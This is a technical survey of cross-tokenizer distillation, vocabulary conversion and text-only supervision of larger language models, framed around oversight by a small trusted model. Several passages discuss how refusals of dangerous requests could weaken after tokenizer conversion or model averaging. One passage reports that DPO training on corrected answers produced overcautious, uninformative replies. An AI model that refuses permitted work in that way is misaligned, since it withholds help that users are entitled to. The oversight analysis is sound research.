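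English prompts that end with a complete word rarely cause trouble, but such prompts cause trouble more often in other languages. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are you going to finish that?* that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. They asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition. Qwen3 32B continued correctly in 94% of Chinese cases when the supplied text ended at a token boundary, but in only 15% when it ended at a word boundary inside a token. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they learn their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

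Chat applications mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's text from the reply. Comparing models with different tokenizers reintroduces it, because the student's token boundaries often fall inside the teacher's tokens.

### Adding up the ways to cover a prefix

Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, corrects the bias without any training. It considers every way the tokenizer could have split the text, including splits whose last token runs past the end:

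1. Find all valid token sequences that cover the prefix, with only the last token allowed to extend beyond it.
2. Use the model to compute the probability of each sequence.
3. Group the sequences by the first byte after the prefix, add up each group and divide by the total.

A token sequence is valid if decoding it to text and tokenizing that text again gives the same sequence. For example, *Hello*, *world* is valid, but *Hello*, *wor*, *ld* is not, because the tokenizer would merge the last two tokens into *world*.

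The next table applies the method to *Hello wor*. Only the 3% for *world* comes from OLMo 2, and the other numbers are invented.

| Tokens after *Hello* | Probability | Next byte |
|---|---|---|
| *world* | 3.0% | *l* |
| *work* | 0.3% | *k* |
| *worries* | 0.1% | *r* |
| *wor*, then a comma | 0.1% | comma |

The total is 3.5%, so the probability of *l* is 3.0 / 3.5, or about 86%. A calculation that gave the model the tokens *Hello* and *wor* directly would have included only the last row.

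ByteSampler stores the sequences as a tree, where each path from root to leaf is one sequence. Without the validity test, the tree would grow exponentially with the length of the text. The test takes little compute. Byte-pair encoding only merges neighbours, so a sequence is valid exactly when every adjacent pair of tokens in it is valid.

A byte-pair tokenizer also needs only a limited number of the following bytes to determine each token. All valid sequences therefore share the same tokens up to a few bytes before the end, and the tree branches only after that. A branching point can have thousands of leaves, such as all tokens that start with a space, but one run of the model there gives all their probabilities.

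### Cost and accuracy

Hayase and colleagues measured how many tokens a model had to process for each of 10,000 random 100-character passages, most of which ended in the middle of a word. Ordinary tokenization required an average of 23.5 tokens, and ByteSampler added 0.72. The method of Phan, Amos and colleagues added 2.09 when it reused earlier computations. Covering the passages without the validity test would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

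The extra 0.72 tokens are for correcting one prefix. Generating text byte by byte requires a separate step for each byte. With Llama 3.1 8B, writing 512 bytes took 2.85 seconds normally and 2.84 seconds when ByteSampler corrected only the end of the prompt. Sampling every byte took 13.7 seconds, nearly five times as long, a ratio close to the average number of bytes in a token.

To check that the conversion preserves the model's predictions, Hayase and colleagues measured how well OLMo 2 1B predicts English text, in bits per character (lower is better).

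| Method | English, OLMo 2 1B | Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting tokens | 0.85 | 3.50 |
| Next character without correction | 6.94 | 5.47 |
| Next character with ByteSampler | 0.87 | 3.43 |

The uncorrected English score is about as bad as guessing evenly among 120 characters. ByteSampler comes close to the original in both languages. The small differences probably mean little, because the token scores rely on an average number of characters per token and come from slightly different positions in the text. In Xu and colleagues' repetition test, ByteSampler raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on Chinese, German and code to 100%.

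Once several models predict bytes, combining their predictions takes simple arithmetic. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of Qwen3 1.7B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have three different tokenizers. The average beat the best single model on five of seven tests of arithmetic, reading and knowledge. They also used byte-level predictions to apply a small model's tuning to a larger model from another developer. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of conversion to other units, such as whole words.

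These methods need the full next-token distribution at several points near the end of a prefix, so in practice both models must have open weights.

### What "exact" leaves out

The method that Hayase and colleagues call exact reproduces the model's distribution over text, except for the probability the model puts on invalid token sequences. For example, a model can produce *wor* followed by *ld*, even though its tokenizer would never split *world* that way. Vieira and colleagues argue that the true probability of a text includes the probability of all such sequences, but their exact algorithm needs exponential time. Their faster version keeps only the most probable sequences.

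The omitted probability seems to be small on ordinary text. Forbidding invalid next tokens changed OLMo 2 1B's average loss by 0.0003 nats per byte, out of 1.056, and changed the 7B model's by even less. Vieira and colleagues' faster version, which does not exclude invalid sequences, had the same loss as ByteSampler when it kept at least three sequences. But Hayase and colleagues note that other studies disagree about whether invalid sequences matter. An average over ordinary documents is also weak evidence of how a tuned model replies to unusual or hostile prompts, where a small probability of misbehaviour could matter.

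The pairwise test fails for tokenizers that use Unigram or WordPiece instead of byte-pair encoding. Hayase and colleagues list Gemma 1 to 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that ByteSampler does not support.

Even byte-pair tokenizers can cause problems, because many split text into chunks before merging, and where they split can depend on what comes next. For example, OLMo 2's tokenizer turns two spaces at the end of a text into one token, but keeps them separate if a digit follows. A token sequence that looks invalid can therefore become valid as the text continues. ByteSampler keeps both tokenizations until later text determines which is valid, whereas earlier exact methods assumed that a sequence that looks invalid stays invalid.

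Special tokens have no bytes, so ByteSampler adds them as extra outcomes and takes their probabilities from the token sequence that ends exactly where the prefix does. When it combines models, it automatically pairs the markers for the start and end of a text, but a developer has to pair the others by hand. Converting to bytes therefore doesn't remove the risk of confusing two models' end-of-turn markers.

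### Scoring the student's tokens with the teacher

Most student models predict tokens, so distillation is simplest if the teacher can score the student's tokens directly. In their paper on likelihood scoring, Phan and colleagues show how to do this between any two byte-pair vocabularies. They score a sequence of tokens by how likely the teacher is to write a text that the student's tokenizer would split into that sequence.

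Multiplying the teacher's byte probabilities is not enough. It gives the probability that the text starts with certain letters, including cases where the next letters would make the student's tokenizer merge them differently. The exact procedure first converts the teacher to bytes and then accounts for the student's merges one at a time. Suppose a merge joins tokens L and R. If the sequence ends in L, the procedure subtracts the cases where R comes next:

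P(sequence, with the merge) = P(sequence, without it) − P(sequence followed by R, without it)

If the sequence does not end in L, the procedure splits any merged tokens back into L and R, and the probability stays the same.

Phan and colleagues illustrate this with an alphabet of two letters, *a* and *b*. The student's first merge creates *ab*, and the second joins *ab* and *a* into *aba*. To find the probability of the tokens *a*, *ab*, the procedure works backwards from the second merge. The sequence ends in *ab*, so it subtracts the cases where *a* follows. Those cases end in *a*, the left half of the first merge, so they need a correction of their own. The result is

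P(*a*, *ab*) = P(*aab*) − [P(*aaba*) − P(*aabab*)] = P(*aab*) − P(*aabaa*)

If both letters are always equally likely, this is 1/8 − 1/32 = 3/32. The excluded text, *aabaa*, is the one in which the tokenizer would have formed *aba*.

Each correction can require further corrections, so the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of merges. The fast approximation follows only the most likely continuations up to the next space and subtracts those that would change the tokens. In the *Hello wor* example, suppose the student has tokens for *wor* and *world*, but splits *work* and *worries* into *wor* and further letters. The teacher assigns the letters *wor* a probability of 3.5%. Subtracting the 3.0% for *world* leaves 0.5% for the student's *wor* token, compared with 0.1% for the teacher's own *wor* token.

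The approximation closely matched the true probabilities when Phan and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 7B to bytes and back to its own tokens. But scoring one token takes about half a second, so scoring only the tokens in a 500-token answer would take more than four minutes. This is a serious obstacle to on-policy distillation, where the teacher has to score new answers in every round. Wang and colleagues' Byte-Prefix Marginalization is much faster because it uses a simpler approximation.

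Phan and colleagues therefore computed the teacher's scores in advance. They distilled Qwen2.5-Math 7B into Gemma 2 2B on 7,500 problems from GSM8K. At each position, they used scores for up to five tokens and grouped the rest into one category.

| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuning on text alone | 47.9 |
| DSKD and fine-tuning | 52.8 |
| ALM and fine-tuning | 53.5 |
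| Likelihood scoring alone | 54.6 |
| Likelihood scoring and fine-tuning | 55.6 |
| Teacher | 88.4 |

Likelihood scoring beat ALM by 2.1 points on GSM8K, but the benchmark has only 1,319 test problems, so the lead is about equal to its standard error. The comparison with fine-tuning on text is more encouraging, because fine-tuning made the student worse. On a dialogue summarization task, likelihood scoring beat ALM by 0.8 points.

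The method takes much less computation when the student's vocabulary consists of the first part of the teacher's merge list, because the teacher's whole distribution over the student's tokens then requires only one run of the model per token. Phan and colleagues used this to shrink the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 1.5B from about 151,000 tokens to 32,000, which reduced its memory use by 12%. After distillation from a larger Qwen model, the smaller version scored 63.0 on GSM8K, compared with 58.1 for the original. Models from different laboratories will rarely have vocabularies related in this way.

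### Training students on byte probabilities

A student that reads and writes bytes avoids the conversion back to tokens. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trains such students from scratch and gets the teacher's byte probabilities from a single run over the text. In one example, the teacher has written the tokens *T* and *iram*, and its next token is *isu* with probability 0.5, *isk* with 0.125 or *is* with 0.125. To predict the byte after the letters *is*, the paper's approximate method ignores the token *is*, because finding what follows it would need another run, and gives *u* 80% and *k* 20%.

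Their exact method adds an end-of-token symbol to the student's alphabet. The probabilities then become 67% for *u*, 17% for *k* and 17% for the new symbol. The conversion loses no information, but the student has to learn where the teacher's tokens end. The method suits a new model better than an existing one with its own tokenizer.

Marathe and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to teach students with about a billion parameters. The byte-level students started out behind the token-level students but overtook them with more training. With the end-of-token symbol, a byte-level student matched the token-level student on one-sixth of the text. It used about six times as much computation on each piece of text, so it saved data but not computation.

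*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Byte-Level Distillation for existing students. The method computes the teacher's byte probabilities with Vieira and colleagues' approximation, which took about two days for one instruction dataset. It then adds ten small output layers to the student, one for each of the next ten bytes. It trains the student with a KL loss on the bytes and ordinary next-byte and next-token prediction. Removing the extra layers after training leaves a normal token model.

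One test moved Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to Qwen2's tokenizer, with the original model as the teacher. MMLU measures general knowledge, and IFEval measures instruction following.

| Method | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.50 | 66.31 |
| Fine-tuning on text alone | 57.11 | 26.74 |
| Byte-Level Distillation | 58.29 | 30.58 |
| ALM and fine-tuning | 58.86 | 58.51 |
| MinED | 58.20 | 62.83 |

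The MMLU scores are similar, but Byte-Level Distillation lost most of the model's ability to follow instructions, which a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed. On IFEval, it closed about 10% of the gap between fine-tuning on text and the original model, while ALM closed 80% and MinED closed 91%.

The design of the output layers may explain part of the failure. The teacher's probability for the second byte of a token depends on the first, but the student's ten layers predict their bytes separately. If the reply could start with *Sorry* or *I*, the student's second layer has to predict the next byte without any information about which word has begun. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the layers with a small network that can use earlier bytes. The student's token output layer is also trained on the text alone, so the byte loss affects its predictions only through the shared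 layers below.

Results were better in mathematics, where Singh and colleagues distilled OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B into Gemma 2 2B. Byte-Level Distillation scored 62.6 on GSM8K, against 61.6 for ALM and 59.3 for fine-tuning on text. The lead over ALM is well within the margin of error, and ALM had scored well above both scores in its own paper, with the same two models but a different training set-up. On the harder MATH problems, Byte-Level Distillation scored 20.1, below the 22.4 for fine-tuning.

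Since no method led on every benchmark, Singh and colleagues conclude that cross-tokenizer distillation "remains a fundamentally open problem". Their results show that making two models comparable is only part of the task, because the student must also be able to learn from the signal in a form that transfers to the tokens it generates.

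## Giving one model the other's vocabulary

A developer can change one model's tokenizer once instead of translating between two tokenizers at every comparison. Both models then have the same list of tokens, so ordinary distillation works without any matching, as does Mitchell and colleagues' method of multiplying by a ratio of small models' probabilities. The change requires some retraining and does some damage to the converted model. Computing byte probabilities avoids the retraining but adds work every time the models run.

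### What changes and what stays

Only two parts of a language model depend directly on its vocabulary. The input embeddings are a table with one vector per token, which the model looks up when that token appears in the input. The output layer, or prediction head, has a second vector for each token. Some models use one table for both. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 4,096, each table holds about 524 million numbers. The layers in between work only with vectors, so they can stay unchanged, at least at first.

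The new tables need starting values. Tokens that exist in both vocabularies can keep their old vectors. A simple rule for the others is to split each one with the old tokenizer and average the vectors of the pieces, so *unhappiness* would start halfway between *un* and *happiness*. Another rule, FOCUS, combines the vectors of shared tokens with similar meanings. The three methods below improve on these rules by predicting better vectors, finding better matches or training the converted model more effectively.

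### Predicting the new embeddings

Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is part of another network's parameters. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Build a random tokenizer from frequent strings in a sample of text, adding noise to the frequencies so that the tokenizers vary.
2. Split each new token with the original tokenizer and feed the vectors of the pieces to the hypernetwork.
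3. Let the hypernetwork output an input vector and an output vector for the token.
4. Run the language model with these vectors and measure how well it predicts the text.
5. Update the hypernetwork, leaving the language model's inner layers unchanged.

After 200,000 rounds, the hypernetwork can produce embeddings for a real tokenizer that was not in its training. The next table shows results for Mistral 7B with GPT-2's tokenizer on five language tests, including MMLU, and with StarCoder's tokenizer on programming.

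| Version | Language tests | MMLU | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 59.6 | 28.1 |
| FOCUS, no training | 55.6 | 38.8 | 13.3 |
| Hypernetwork, no training | 73.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 |
| Hypernetwork, then 800 million tokens | 74.9 | 54.4 | 27.6 |
| Original tokenizer, same extra training | 76.8 | 57.8 | 26.7 |

Further training nearly closed the gap in programming, but the model still scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU. The extra training alone lowered its score by 1.8 points, so the new tokenizer probably accounts for the rest.

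The same hypernetwork also worked on Mistral's chat version, because tuning had barely changed the embeddings. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations from 1 to 10, the chat model's score fell from 7.33 to 6.56 with GPT-2's tokenizer, and further training raised it to 6.82 at best. With its own tokenizer and the untuned model's embeddings, the chat model scored 7.48. Most of the effect of tuning therefore seems to be in the inner layers, but those layers work less well with predicted embeddings.

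### Matching tokens by co-occurrence

*TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) instead matches each new token to the most similar old one. It splits the same texts with both tokenizers and uses GloVe, an older technique that gives similar vectors to tokens that tend to have the same neighbours. Each new token copies the embeddings of the old token with the most similar GloVe vector, while shared tokens keep their own. Training then updates only the two tables for 2,500 steps and the whole model for another 2,500. Finding the matches takes less than two hours on a CPU server, whereas a hypernetwork for a model with 2.8 billion parameters took about 660 GPU hours.

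Pythia 1B, a small open model, was moved to Gemma's vocabulary, which shares few tokens with its own. Its average on six multiple-choice tests fell from 49.6 to 48.4. After the same number of steps, the average was 45.5 with the hypernetwork and 45.0 with FOCUS.

Li and colleagues report that TokAlign recovers 98% of the original performance on average across several vocabularies. This figure is generous because it includes points a model could get by guessing. Pythia with random vectors for the new tokens scored 35.6, which is about chance but still 72% of the original score. Counting only points above 35.6, TokAlign kept about 92% of the original performance in the move to Gemma's vocabulary. It also had the advantage of training on Pythia's own pretraining texts, and most laboratories do not publish such texts for their models.

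### What a shared vocabulary adds to distillation

Once Pythia had a stronger model's vocabulary, Li and colleagues could distil token probabilities directly into Pythia. They compared this with sentence-level distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's written answers. The teacher in the next table is Qwen2 7B, and each cell gives the average scores with zero and five examples in the prompt.

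| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 / 49.4 | 56.1 / 57.3 |
| Teacher's written answers | 49.9 / 50.6 | 57.4 / 59.6 |
| Tasks' own training data, no teacher | 53.1 / 53.8 | 61.1 / 61.3 |
| Tasks' own training data and teacher's probabilities | 54.0 / 55.8 | 61.7 / 63.5 |

Token-level distillation beat sentence-level distillation by 4.4 points on average, but the token-level students also trained on the tasks' own answers, while the sentence-level students trained only on the teacher's. Using the teacher's probabilities added just 1.4 points over training on the same data without a teacher. With Gemma 7B as the teacher, the probabilities lowered all four scores.

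The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much more token probabilities convey than text. A cleaner test would train both students on the teacher's answers and give one of them the teacher's probabilities as well. This would also be closer to alignment, where there are often no known correct answers to train on.

### Training the converted model to imitate itself

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* converts a model to a new tokenizer by distilling it into a copy of itself. The copy has the new tokenizer and averaged initial token embeddings, and ALM trains it to match the original model. The experiments used two instruction-tuned models and about 0.6 billion tokens of instruction data.

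| Model | Tokenizer and training | MMLU | Chinese exams | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 56.9 | 30.7 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen2, fine-tuning on text | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.2 | 51.6 |
| | Qwen2, MinED | 51.8 | 28.8 | 57.1 | 53.0 |
| | Qwen2, ALM | 53.6 | 31.6 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| | Bytes, ALM | 51.0 | 29.3 | 44.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 62.4 | 40.2 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
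| | Qwen2, fine-tuning on text | 60.7 | 29.6 | 65.6 | 55.7 |
| | Qwen2, MinED | 60.9 | 29.4 | 71.0 | 57.3 |
| | Qwen2, ALM | 61.6 | 33.3 | 76.3 | 58.6 |
| | Bytes, ALM | 55.9 | 33.2 | 49.2 | 52.0 |

ALM gave the best average for both models with Qwen2's tokenizer. Llama followed instructions almost as well as before, but Gemma lost 9.3 points on IFEval, more than with any other method tested. Llama's vocabulary is probably closer to Qwen2's than Gemma's is, judging by NVIDIA's counts for newer versions of these tokenizers. Llama's result may not be typical, since IFEval fell by 7.8 points when Singh and colleagues made the same conversion with ALM and fine-tuning, compared with 2.5 for that combination here.

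Llama may have lost 6.9 points on Chinese exams because the training data contained too little Chinese to improve the vectors for Qwen2's many Chinese tokens by much. A behaviour that rarely comes up in the conversion data, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request, could get worse for the same reason.

Conversion to bytes hurt both models much more, lowering IFEval scores by 18 points for Gemma and 27 for Llama. Adding ordinary fine-tuning to ALM recovered 7.6 of those points for Gemma and 9.6 for Llama. Longer training and a different design can do better. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B to bytes by adding small networks that group bytes into token-sized patches for the original inner layers. They first trained the new parts to reproduce the original model, then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens. The converted model's mathematics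 average fell from 55.3 to 48.9, but the unconverted model also fell to 49.8 after training on the same data, so the switch to bytes explains little of the loss.

Minixhofer and colleagues also restored instruction following without further training. They took the inner-layer weights of a tuned Olmo, subtracted those of the untuned Olmo, and added the difference to the byte model. Its IFEval score rose from 31.1 to 67.4, compared with 66.9 for the tuned Olmo. This works only if the tuned inner layers are compatible with untuned embeddings, which was true of many but not all of the models the team checked. The tuned model must also derive from the same original model, since another laboratory's weights would not correspond to the byte model's.

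Adding weights in this way worked much less well for Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They added new tokens to the untuned Qwen2.5 7B, trained it on one of seven other languages, and then added the weight changes from chat tuning. The resulting models scored 36% to 45% on IFEval, against 70% for the original chat model. The language training had changed the inner layers, so the chat-tuning changes may have fitted them less well.

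### Averaging models that share a vocabulary

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* converted Gemma and Llama to Qwen2's tokenizer, then averaged their next-token probabilities with those of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The combination scored 60.8 on the seven tests, compared with 59.3 for the original Llama, the best of the three on its own. Keeping the original tokenizers and matching vocabularies with MinED gave 59.5, so conversion added about 1.3 points. Single models about as large as the three combined scored much higher, with 66.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 71.4 for Qwen2.5 7B.

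Averaging also diluted the strengths of individual models. The combination scored 64.3 on IFEval, 12 points below the converted Llama, because the other two models were worse at following instructions. If only one of three models reliably refuses dangerous requests, the other two could easily outweigh it in a plain average.

### Which model to convert

Conversion requires a model's weights, so if the larger model is closed, only the smaller one can be converted. For that, the larger model's tokenizer must be public, and a shared vocabulary still doesn't provide any probabilities that the interface doesn't return. Conversion therefore helps most when the larger model has open weights but takes a lot of compute to retrain.

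Even then, converting the smaller model is usually the better choice. The ALM experiments covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much compute converting a larger model would take and how much damage it would do. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence from a slightly larger model, Gemma 3 12B. It added over 80,000 Ukrainian tokens with a few GPU hours of training, and the model's average on one group of tests fell only from 78.18 to 77.27. But *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), which describes replacing the tokenizer of models with 7 and 11 billion parameters, warns of a substantial risk that the models forget what they had learned.

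The drawback is that earlier tests of the smaller, trusted model may not hold for its converted copy. Overseers would have to test the copy, though a small model takes little compute to run and they can compare its answers directly with the original's. Multiplying by the ratio of two small models' probabilities requires converting both the tuned and the untuned version. Using the same new embeddings in both might cancel some of the errors, but none of these experiments tried it. If a trusted model has to work with several larger models, each new vocabulary requires another copy and another round of tests.

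### Whether refusals survive

There appears to be no published test of whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after a complete change of tokenizer. The conversion experiments above measure knowledge, reasoning, programming, conversation and instruction following.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether a model still refuses harmful requests after its vocabulary is replaced. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that when weights were copied from models that refuse into versions that do not, refusals depended mainly on the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Replacing the embeddings leaves these layers in place. However, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. A new output layer changes how the model chooses those tokens, so a small error there could turn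 a refusal into compliance.

The closest direct test is by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who added 10,000 tokens to chat models without removing the old ones. After training on the new language, the models usually did better than the originals on translated tests of toxicity and implicit hate, which check whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to harmful ones. Results on TruthfulQA were mixed, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 14 points with the simplest method. The gains may partly reflect better language skills, since the original models were weak in some of these languages. None of the tests measures whether a model refuses a request.

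Their experiments also show that the markers in the chat template matter. Training on plain text had changed these markers' vectors, so the best method copied the original ones back and blended the inner layers with the original model's. Without the copied vectors, Llama's average IFEval score fell from 47% to 39%, and its GSM8K score fell from 58% to 37%. A complete change of tokenizer can replace the markers themselves, so they are an obvious thing to check if a converted model stops refusing.

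## Supervising a larger model through text alone

Developers don't need to match tokens, vocabularies or architectures if they pass only text or scores between the models. The supervisor's weights can be closed, because it only has to write or judge text. Developers usually need to be able to fine-tune the larger model, either through open weights or through its provider's fine-tuning service, but a small model can correct another model's finished answers without that access.

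### Answers to imitate

The simplest form is standard black-box distillation, in which developers fine-tune the larger model on answers written by the supervisor. The larger model gets a target at every token, but the target is only the token the supervisor happened to write. Suppose the supervisor refuses a borderline request 90% of the time. A single answer will probably be a refusal, which doesn't show that the supervisor sometimes complies. Estimating the refusal rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes 100 answers to the same request, while the supervisor's probabilities for the first few tokens would provide most of that information at once.

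A model can learn a lot from written answers alone. Solutions from a mathematics teacher model, for example, gave Gemma 2 2B most of its improvement even without the teacher's probabilities. But that teacher was much better at the task than its student. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that when the supervisor is the weaker model, direct distillation limits the student to a lower level of performance and damages abilities it already has. The text may also carry traits of the model that wrote it, including some that no reader would notice.

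### Preference labels

A small model can instead mark the better of two answers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Train the small model on pairs of answers that people have labelled.
2. Have it label new pairs.
3. Train the larger model on the new labels.

The larger model can write both answers in a preference pair, so it doesn't have to imitate the small model's writing. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can improve a model even when the preferred answer is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers.

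A preference label cannot single out particular words. The DPO loss depends only on each answer's total log probability, so it weights every token in the preferred answer equally. If that answer contains both a useful safety warning and bullet points, one pair is not enough to tell which of them the judge preferred. Many pairs with varied formatting could separate the two.

The supervisor's size also seems to matter. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's alignment improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion parameters.

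### Scores from a reward model

With reinforcement learning, the larger model gets feedback on its own answers. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The larger model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. The reward model splits each answer with its own tokenizer and returns a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer's advantage.
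4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token in the best answer gets 1.34, whether it is a comma or part of the decisive sentence. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities would give each token its own advantage.

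Scoring several answers gives the larger model feedback on more alternatives than imitating one answer does, but only on alternatives that it writes itself. If all four of its answers comply with a dangerous request and get the same low score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists sparsity and poor interpretability as the limits of single scores. Written critiques convey more, though some training methods can't use them directly. Process reward models score each step of a solution. Both add detail without any token matching. A reward model can also choose among finished drafts without training the larger model.

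### Corrections from a small model

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite other models' answers. They collected several open models' answers to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles, leaving acceptable ones unchanged. They first trained the small model to copy answers, then to produce the revised answer from the question and the original answer.

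Ji and colleagues argue that improving an existing answer takes less capacity than writing one. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used each one, without further tuning, on 11 other models. A corrector needs only the other model's text, so these models could include GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The next table shows results on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. Each number is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost.

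| Model being corrected | 2B corrector: helpfulness / harmlessness | 7B corrector: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.5 / 29.2 | 16.3 / 28.0 |
| Claude 2 | 48.0 / 14.4 | 69.4 / 42.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | 22.6 / 65.3 | 38.2 / 70.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 21.3 / 7.2 | −6.6 / 4.1 |

The 29.2 for GPT-4 could mean that the corrected answer was less harmful in 40% of comparisons and more harmful in 10.8%, with ties in the rest. It does not mean that 29.2% of harmful answers disappeared. Llama 2 70B Chat, which had already undergone extensive safety training, improved little in harmlessness. The paper's headline gain of 68.9% in helpfulness for the 7B corrector comes from tests of empathy and dialogue summaries, while the average on the two safety datasets was 21.9%.

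The results show that a small model can improve the behaviour of a much larger one from another laboratory, but the improvement came only partly from the small model's own judgement, because GPT-4 and people wrote many of the corrections it learned from. GPT-4 also helped judge the results and may have favoured answers in its own style. All three correctors made GPT-4 0.2 to 1.2 points less reliable on TruthfulQA, so they had no better knowledge of the facts than GPT-4 did.

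A correction conveys more than a label because it shows which words to change, but it gives only one alternative to the original. Correction also requires a second model to write every answer, and a small model could make a difficult answer worse if it doesn't understand it. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time while the larger model is still writing.

Corrections can also serve as training data. Ji and colleagues had a corrector revise Alpaca 7B's answers, then fine-tuned three models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the corrected answers. This raised harmlessness by about 60 points and helpfulness by 8 to 28 points. When they instead trained the 7B model with DPO to prefer the corrected answer to the original, harmlessness rose by 57 points but helpfulness fell by 51. They attribute the fall to overcautious answers with little information.

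### Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model?

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, people and larger models had supplied much of the judgement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the labels come only from a weaker model. Their experiment at OpenAI was meant as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves:

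1. Tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, measure its accuracy, and have it label new examples.
2. Tune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels.
3. Tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a reference.

The gap recovered measures how far the large student gets from the weak supervisor's accuracy towards the reference:

gap recovered = (student − weak) / (strong reference − weak)

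If the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong reference 80 and the student 74, the student has recovered 14 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and reference, or 70%. A student that matches its supervisor recovers 0%, and one that scores lower gets a negative value. The measure is unreliable when the gap is narrow. With a reference score of 62, one point of noise in the student's score would change the result by 50 percentage points.

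Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by seven orders of magnitude. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the share of the performance gap they recovered depended heavily on the task. On 22 language classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% with supervisors closer to their own size. On the task most relevant to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

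"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" explains as elicitation the cases where a large model outperforms its weaker supervisor. In this view, the large model already knows much of what it needs from pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to perform. One remedy for bad labels therefore adds a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

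No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues say their experiment may be too easy for two reasons. Pretraining text already contains human-level answers, so the abilities may be unusually easy to elicit. Future models may also be better at imitating people than these students were at imitating small models, and so could more easily copy human errors. All the models shared the same general architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment did not test supervision between models from different laboratories.

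### Supervisors from other families

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with open models, including pairs from different developers. They combined four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and averaged the results over 15 tasks.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
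| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

By these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of mistakes and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. Where the supervisor was right and the reference was wrong, students trained on the weak labels were right 42.2% of the time, so they also learned things that correct labels had not elicited.

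A supervisor from another laboratory may therefore have an advantage, since it is more likely to make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers, so this advantage could gradually shrink.

More recent results on preferences are much better than the original 10%, but may not carry over to other models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a newer one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, a team of AI agents then developed a method that recovered 97%.

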